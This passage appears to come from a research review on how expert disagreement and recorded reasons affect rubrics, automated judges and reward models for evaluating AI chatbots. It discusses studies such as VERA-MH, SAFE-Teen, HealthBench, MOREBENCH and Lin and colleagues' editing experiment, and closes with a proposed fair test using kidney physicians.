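Experts may instead disagree mostly because researchers give them vague questions and too little information. If so, better rubrics, more context and some discussion should bring their ratings closer together. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, and warn that long discussions can make experts conform to the group. But other researchers have found much better agreement on one of the topics that divided the psychiatrists most.

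VERA-MH is a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In an early trial described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The researchers blamed limited training and unclear response options.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) then revised the rubric and built a 30-item form with a definition for each item. They trained six clinicians to use it, and three of them rated each of 90 conversations. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77, and pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. This is a large improvement, but the conversations and the raters had changed along with the rubric and the training, so it isn't clear how much each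 contributed.

In 27.5% of the remaining disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm". Bentley and colleagues explain that on their form, different answers to a single item can lead to opposite overall ratings. If one clinician overlooked a crisis-line number that the other saw, their ratings would look like a difference in philosophy.

The high agreement has two other possible explanations. All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and may have shared its approach to risk. The people who wrote the rubric had also decided some value questions in advance. Under their rules, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI can't get the top rating for that part of the test. A and C could both have applied that rule without either changing their mind about it. So the alpha of 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply a standard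 consistently, but not that they would have chosen it.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, had less success with a more varied group. Ten clinicians from different specialties and workplaces rated 30 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers, in two rounds of calibration. The sessions helped, but alpha among the three clinicians who rated each conversation was still only 0.55. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to values, priorities and assumptions, citing the psychiatrists' study, but they didn't test this explanation. For example, the clinicians disagreed about how actively a chatbot should check for risk if doing so might raise new worries. That question is partly factual, because researchers can study how teenagers react to being asked.

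The largest dataset offers some evidence that context helps. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed about 61,000 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Compared with cases where nothing was uncertain, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, but almost unchanged when the medicine itself was uncertain. However, missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing them would leave most of it in place.

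Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. This is very different from the result for the psychiatrists, perhaps because it is easier to be consistent about one criterion with a yes-or-no answer. The physicians could still differ in their values, since one who wants chatbots to refer people to a doctor early would be strict only in cases where referral was an issue. About 82% of the variation was specific to the case in some such way, but some of that could equally be slips, and we can't tell without repeat ratings.

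Experts probably disagree less than a first round of ratings suggests. Clarifying the question and supplying missing facts takes little effort, so researchers should do both before concluding that a disagreement is about values.

### A model that takes sides

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, shows what can be lost when nobody records a disagreement. He ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. In the second round, 23 experts in education, computing and related fields rated the importance of 48 principles for AI in teaching on a nine-point scale.

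Autenrieth found that the experts were divided on emotional matters, although their median rating for attending to learners' emotional well-being was 7, which looks like mild approval. About 45% thought AI could improve the atmosphere for learning, while about 55% had fundamental concerns, for example that its sympathy would be inauthentic or manipulative, or that software can't process emotions well enough.

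In the last round, 17 experts chose between two ways of handling a stressed learner. Only one wanted the AI to provide emotional support itself. Eight wanted it to recognise the stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight said both were important, depending on the context.

Autenrieth then turned the principles into 144 short scenarios and asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, which it preferred in every possible pair, repeating each comparison ten times. The model's answers were very consistent, and it favoured the emotional scenarios more than those on any other topic, choosing them in 60% of comparisons. It also took a clear position on whether AI should transmit values or stay neutral, rejecting false balance. Of the 17 experts, nine wanted both approaches, five wanted AI to transmit values actively and three preferred neutrality.

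Some of this decisiveness came from the format. The model could answer only "A" or "B", while the experts could say "both". The model could show indifference only by splitting its answers, and it split them evenly for about 10% of pairs. The 60% figure also covers scenarios about things like curiosity and absorption in a task, so we can't infer from it whether the model would comfort a stressed learner or refer her to a teacher.

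A tutoring system has to respond somehow when a student says she is failing and can't cope. If it comforts her, its reply won't show that only one of the 17 experts wanted AI to handle this alone. A school that had the experts' answers could ask for a system that refers students to staff. Knowing the reasons of the eight experts who said "it depends" would help further, because the percentages don't show what it depends on.

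Reasons would also help researchers separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Researchers can test whether software misreads students' emotions, but not whether inauthentic comfort from a machine is worth having. Some of the disputes in the study may only have needed clearer wording. After Autenrieth rewrote six disputed principles with concrete examples, the experts reached consensus on two, although six of the 23 experts had dropped out by then.

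### What to do with a disagreement about values

If experts still disagree after researchers have dealt with careless mistakes, differing interpretations and factual disputes, the researchers can write separate rubrics, report the range of views or ask someone to decide.

**Separate rubrics** keep each expert's standard intact. One could require every reply to say that it comes from an AI, as C wanted, and another could accept a recommendation to see a professional, as A did. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their framework before they start rating, so that researchers know the outlook behind each rating. This also avoids some of the doubts about explanations given afterwards. A specific standard such as "must say it is an AI" is more useful than a label like "safety-first", because researchers can check whether the expert sticks to it. A crisis line could then choose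 the rubric that suits its callers. The choice is harder for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who can't know whether the next user is idly curious or in danger.

Reporting the distribution means publishing "eight would refer, eight say it depends, one would give support directly" instead of a median. A developer can also report how well a chatbot does under each standard, and have a human review the kinds of conversation that divide experts most. A small panel, such as three psychiatrists, can establish that a view exists, but not how common it is.

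**A named authority has to decide** when the system can follow only one rule. The clinical director of a mental health service might require the reminder in every reply, and record the reasons along with A's objection. Bentley and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when three clinicians gave three different answers in one of their 450 sets of ratings, and the researchers used the psychologist's. That is reasonable for a single rating, but a director setting a general rule should also hear from patients. Frequent reminders could drive away people who have no other support, while too few could encourage people to rely too much on a chatbot.

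An average also settles the question, but nobody has chosen the result or has to defend it. A director who has written down the reasons can reconsider them. If, in a trial, the reminders didn't change what isolated users did next, C might stop asking for them, and the director could drop the rule.

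## Whether recorded reasons improve AI systems and their evaluation

The clinical director's written reasons help any colleague who reads them, but they change a chatbot only if somebody puts them in a form it can use. Suppose the kidney physician says that waiting time matters because people get sicker on dialysis. That reason can enter a system in four ways:

1. A developer writes a rubric item, such as "considers whether the patient's health is declining", and scores the system's answers against it.
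2. The developer gives her words to a language model that judges answers or predicts her choices.
3. The developer trains a model on her choices together with her explanations, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it produces).
4. A statistician uses the reason to correct the weights that the usual formula inferred from her choices, for instance by replacing years of waiting with a measure of health.

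Most of the studies below test whether the resulting system predicts people's judgments on new cases, which is easier to measure than the system's reasons. A hospital might also want a system that decides for the physician's reasons, even if that makes it no more accurate. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 members of the public to imagine several AI systems of equal accuracy. About 87% could think of a situation where they would prefer the one that reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. That wording makes the option hard to turn down. When the researchers named 16 specific uses, a clear majority preferred it for only five, including medical allocation and bail. They also point out that nobody can reliably verify whether a model acts on the principles its developers give it.

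### Nine experts and a small language model

The closest test with experts is *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, May 2026). It used experts' existing scores for business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The scores covered six dimensions: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, whether the need was real, market size and competitive advantage. Nine experts took part, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years' experience.

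Each expert later filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they scored each dimension. At the end, they gave scores and short explanations for several example proposals.

For each expert in turn, the researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, give the scores that this expert had given. They kept most of the proposals back for testing and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. They tried prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and model editing, which changes a few of a model's parameters to produce a particular output and leaves the rest mostly alone. They tested the questionnaire answers only with editing. Averaged over the nine experts, the results were:

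| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A prompt with the proposal and a description of the dimension | 16% |
| The same prompt with a few of the expert's scores as examples | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% |
| Editing, with the expert's background | 29% |
| Editing, with background and stated criteria | 26% |
| Editing, with background, criteria and explained examples | 24% |

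Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and raised it by two percentage points for another. Criteria and explained examples together also did worse than background alone for seven of the nine. The largest falls were about 13 points.

Many of the other falls are tiny. One expert's fall of 2.33 points is consistent with a change in one judgment out of 43, and even the largest fall is consistent with a change in eight out of 60. If the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would go in the same direction about 7% of the time. So the study gives fairly good evidence that the explanations didn't help this model, and weaker evidence that they harmed it.

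The comparison with fine-tuning is even less reliable. For the expert whose editing results are consistent with a test set of 43 judgments, the fine-tuning result is consistent with a set of 55, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same cases.

### Why more explanation might not help

Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgment is tacit. An expert can say "I look for a clear advantage over competitors" but may be unable to explain how she weighs a slightly better product against a much stronger rival. A model given only the stated criterion may apply it too rigidly.

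They also suggest that the criteria may be later rationalisations, since the experts filled in the questionnaire after they had finished scoring.

Another possibility is that the experts' standards had changed. When the researchers asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are only a rough guide. If they are typical, an expert's earlier scores would match her later ones less than half the time, and 29% for an edited model looks much less like failure.

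Accuracy also varied by dimension. It averaged between 33% and 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for need and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that the three lower-scoring dimensions require outside knowledge or value judgments, while a reader can judge the others mostly from the proposal. This explanation doesn't fit market size well, because a reader can't determine it from the proposal alone and the paper elsewhere lists it among the subjective dimensions.

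The very low figures also suggest a simpler problem. On a five-point scale, for example, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a model that is right 4% of the time is probably wrong in a consistent direction, perhaps because it rates most proposals as more innovative than the experts do. An expert could correct that without drawing on tacit knowledge, by saying "I hardly ever give the top score".

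Editing a model may be a poor way to give it reasons, and this is the explanation that matters most for other projects. Developers have mostly used editing to change facts, such as who holds an office, and a page of criteria is a very different kind of input. The researchers acknowledge that they used one editing method on one small model. They didn't put the criteria in a prompt for a stronger model, which is how many developers would use them.

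A simple control would help separate these explanations. The researchers could edit each model with a different expert's criteria of about the same length. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the extra text would be the likely cause. If it fell much further, the expert's own criteria would contain something useful that editing only partly used.

Counting only exact matches may also have hidden some benefit from criteria, which could have brought predictions closer without making more of them exactly right. Editing cut the share of predictions that missed by two points or more from 54% with the plain prompt to 42%, but the paper doesn't break this down by type of information.

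Editing with a single example raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which example the researchers used. A developer with an hour of an expert's time may therefore gain more from picking informative cases than from asking about every case. It also makes sense to compare versions with and without the explanations before using them.

### Interviews turned into standards

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for expert reasoning. It describes a method that Forum AI uses to build automated judges. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, and the paper reports no independent check. Forum AI also keeps its test sets private so that AI companies can't tailor their models to them, which makes it difficult for outsiders to repeat the work.

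The interviews start from concrete AI outputs. The interviewer asks which details the expert noticed, what she compared them with and what would have changed her mind. This method looks for standards that many experts share, whereas the BC Protocol records how one expert thinks. A small group turns the interviews into written standards with rating scales, and other experts use these to label examples. Engineers then adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the labels.

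Forum AI first applied this to AI answers about the news. One standard sorts each cited source into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and another flags state-controlled outlets. On new examples, two experts who hadn't helped write the standards agreed well about source type (an alpha of 0.83) and less well about state control (0.69). The judge's F1 scores against the final expert labels were 0.81 for source type and 0.97 for state control. F1 combines how often a judge's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. For political neutrality, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86.

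The researchers then asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build judges of source quality without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts much more closely on which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's judge and 0.03 for Claude Code's. Its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources were off by an average of 13 points out of 100, compared with 28 and 29 for the other two.

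Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that encoding expert reasoning is the critical step. Their comparison can't show that, because the expert-guided judge had several other advantages. It had the written standards, and its builders could check it repeatedly against expert labels. The other two agents got a minimal description of the task, no labels and a single round of revision. They also had to guess what counted as a bad source, and the experts' definition included anything commercial, informal or state-controlled. A judge that is given the standards used to score it will nearly always do better than one that isn't, whether or not those standards came from good reasoning.

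A fairer comparison would give one judge only the labels, another the labels and standards, and a third the labels, standards and experts' explanations. The researchers call their comparison preliminary and plan tests of this kind.

Source type is also an easy case for this method, because an expert can usually look up what kind of organisation runs a website. Neutrality involves more contested values, and the comparison with the unguided agents didn't cover it. Under Forum AI's standards, a chatbot fails to be neutral if it refuses a user's request to argue for a political position. Many editors might disagree, and the paper accepts that reasonable people can.

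When experts still disagree about a label after discussion, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. In a disagreement like the psychiatrists', the judge would learn only the winning side's standard. The researchers acknowledge that a single label can hide meaningful ambiguity, and they plan to record it.

### From answering questions to reflecting on examples

Studies with lay participants have compared talking and labelling more directly. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. Each of the 388 participants covered one of three topics: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

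Interviewing people generally worked at least as well as having them describe their preferences in writing. For preferences about articles, it also worked better than having them label examples for the same length of time. For questions about stealing bread, the study was too small to establish an advantage over written descriptions. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", so a developer who encoded the written rule would have got that case wrong.

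Because GPT-4 is now an old model, this work is best read as an early demonstration. Later researchers asked people to react to examples and explain their reactions, hoping this would help people work out what they wanted. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that learns one person's standard through conversation. The system is a reward model, which scores an AI agent's behaviour so that developers can train the agent to get higher scores. It is "verbal" because a language model reads the whole conversation and decides whether new behaviour meets the person's standard.

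In the first study, 21 people from a Canadian university watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid where each agent owned an orchard, and judged whether it acted respectfully. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of what appears to be the same work, gives the question: "Does the agent act respectfully? Please explain your reasoning using 1-3 sentences." The system then guessed the basis for each person's judgments and suggested other things to consider, such as whether the agent picked up garbage. The person could accept or reject these suggestions.

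The system was 68% accurate on new scenarios, compared with 59% for a version that had people's explanations but no reflective conversation. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50%. In a second study, in which nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger, the figures were 65% and 53%. Both versions included explanations, so the gain seems to come from reflecting on reasons rather than just having them.

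The researchers also trained a small conventional model on 30 labels from each person, without explanations. It scored 59% in the first study, well below the conversation, but 79% in the second, where it did much better than the conversation. People disagreed more about respect than about the car, and they often combined several conditions when judging respect, so explanations may be more useful when a standard is unusual or complicated.

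Blair and colleagues emphasise that their system needs few examples, but it took more of people's time than labelling. The conversations averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, the car study. At the speed people labelled scenarios, 30 labels would take about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. In the car study, 30 labels also produced a better predictor than the conversations did.

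The conversation may also have changed what the system was trying to predict. Several people revised their idea of respect after reading its suggestions, and everyone labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so part of the system's advantage could come from persuading people to adopt a standard it had already put into words. The language models were also weak by current standards. The 2025 paper names GPT-3.5 and the earlier account names GPT-4 Turbo, and a newer model might get much more out of the same conversations.

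### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Reasons can also improve an evaluation without predicting anyone's choices. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for testing language models, with rubrics that mostly score how a model reasons instead of what it decides. The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 items that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the rubric.

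Another language model checks which items a response satisfies. Two experts who made the same checks agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75.

This kind of scoring shows differences that can't be seen from a verdict alone. On average, the models tested satisfied 81% of the items about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about explaining how different considerations fit together. However, a longer response has more chances to mention what the rubric lists. In some model families, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones, perhaps because they wrote out more steps. A model can also mention every stakeholder without taking any of them into account.

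If a rubric like this favoured particular verdicts, it would bring back the answer key that value elicitation was supposed to do without. The researchers tested for this by having one group of experts write high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion in each of 30 dilemmas, while another group argued equally carefully for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.53 and 0.55.

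This test could easily miss a bias in every rubric towards the conclusion its author prefers. Because the researchers assigned conclusions at random, each group would argue for the author's preferred side about half the time, and the advantages would cancel out. It would be better to ask each rubric's author which conclusion they favour and check whether reasoning for that side scores higher.

About 24% of the items also concern outcomes, such as whether the advice is helpful and avoids recommending anything illegal or harmful. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending reporting rules. An item against illegal advice could count against one of the two answers, whatever reasons the model gives.

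A rubric item that grades reasoning can still favour one answer to a question of value. Suppose a rubric for the kidney case gives three points for "counts the patient's dependents in his favour". A physician who thinks dependents shouldn't count will lose those points however well she argues. If the item is instead "considers whether dependents should count", she can earn the points by explaining why they shouldn't. This wording still rewards treating the question as worth raising.

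A rubric for reasoning contains an answer key that specifies which considerations belong in a good answer, though it can leave the verdict open. Specifying them is harmless for an item such as "gets the survival figures right". For items about values, developers can ask experts who reject a value whether they could satisfy the item without pretending to agree. *MOREBENCH* doesn't report having two experts independently write rubrics for the same dilemma, so it isn't clear how much of each key depends on who wrote it.

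### When a choice and a reason conflict

A system that uses both choices and reasons needs a rule for cases where they conflict. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem using data from a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. The 1,376 participants, who were citizens rather than experts, divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them wrote at least one reason for their choices. The researchers then estimated how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

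Their rule is that the written reason takes precedence. They base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who value something treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If that is right, the values behind a considered choice should appear in the explanation for it.

For example, suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. The researchers initially assume that all five values are linked to the first policy, but only cost-effectiveness and nature to the second. Her choices alone therefore give those two values 100 points each and the other three 60 each. But she explains only her choice of the first policy, and mentions only self-determination. Under the method, this means cost-effectiveness and nature weren't her reasons for that choice, so they drop to 40 points each. The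 method then breaks the tie among the other three in favour of self-determination, because she mentioned it, and it ranks first.

To test the method, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the one that used choices alone. Using only the reasons worked almost as well.

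This is weaker support for the rule than it seems. The evaluators had read the written reasons, so their preference for methods that used those reasons is unsurprising. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged (a kappa of 0.25). The method that used choices alone was also easy to beat, because the starting assumptions linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so cost-effectiveness ranked first or joint first for every participant. Nobody asked the participants whether any of the rankings were right.

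The rule also treats silence as evidence, which could be a mistake. A system that followed it would conclude that the four children weren't among the kidney physician's reasons, because she didn't mention them when the interviewer asked her to explain.

Liscio and colleagues recommend asking participants about conflicts between their choices and their reasons, starting with the participants for whom the two differ most. In a simulation, this order did no better than picking participants at random. With only ten physicians to interview, researchers can ask each of them about every conflict, so they don't need to decide whom to ask first.

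### What a fair test needs

To find out whether reasons improve predictions, researchers need to compare choices alone with choices and reasons from the same experts, who spend the same amount of time on each, and test both on new cases. None of the studies that compared ways of building a system or estimating values did all of this:

| Study | Experts | Same people in both conditions | Equal time | Choices with and without reasons | New cases |
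|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, using model editing | Yes |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Blair and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, using different kinds of model | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Roughly, for one topic of three | Yes |
| Liscio and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A test with kidney physicians could work like this:

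1. Each physician silently decides 60 pairs of patients, which the researchers keep back for testing.
2. In one half-hour session, she decides as many other pairs as she can without explaining them. In another, she decides fewer pairs and gives her reasons. Half the physicians explain in the first session and half in the second, with a few weeks in between.
3. The researchers build one system from each session, using the same language model and whatever method works best for that kind of data. They choose the methods on practice data before looking at the test pairs.
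4. Each physician decides some of the test pairs again at the end.

Equal time matters because explaining is slow. If a silent choice takes 30 seconds, the physician can make 60 in half an hour, but perhaps only 15 with reasons. Asking for reasons is better only if those 15 explanations improve the system more than the 45 extra choices would have. The researchers should also choose informative pairs for both sessions, so that neither system does worse because it had less useful examples.

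The repeated pairs show how consistently each physician answers and may reveal whether her views have changed. If her second answers differ systematically from her first, the researchers should report how well each system predicts both sets.

With about 20 physicians, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points. This assumes that the two systems disagree on a fifth of the test pairs and that the true gain varies across physicians with a standard deviation of five points. A study of nine experts could easily miss a gain of that size.

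The researchers can build a third system from each physician's choices and a colleague's reasons. If it predicts her choices as well as the system that uses her own reasons, a developer could interview a few physicians instead of all 20.
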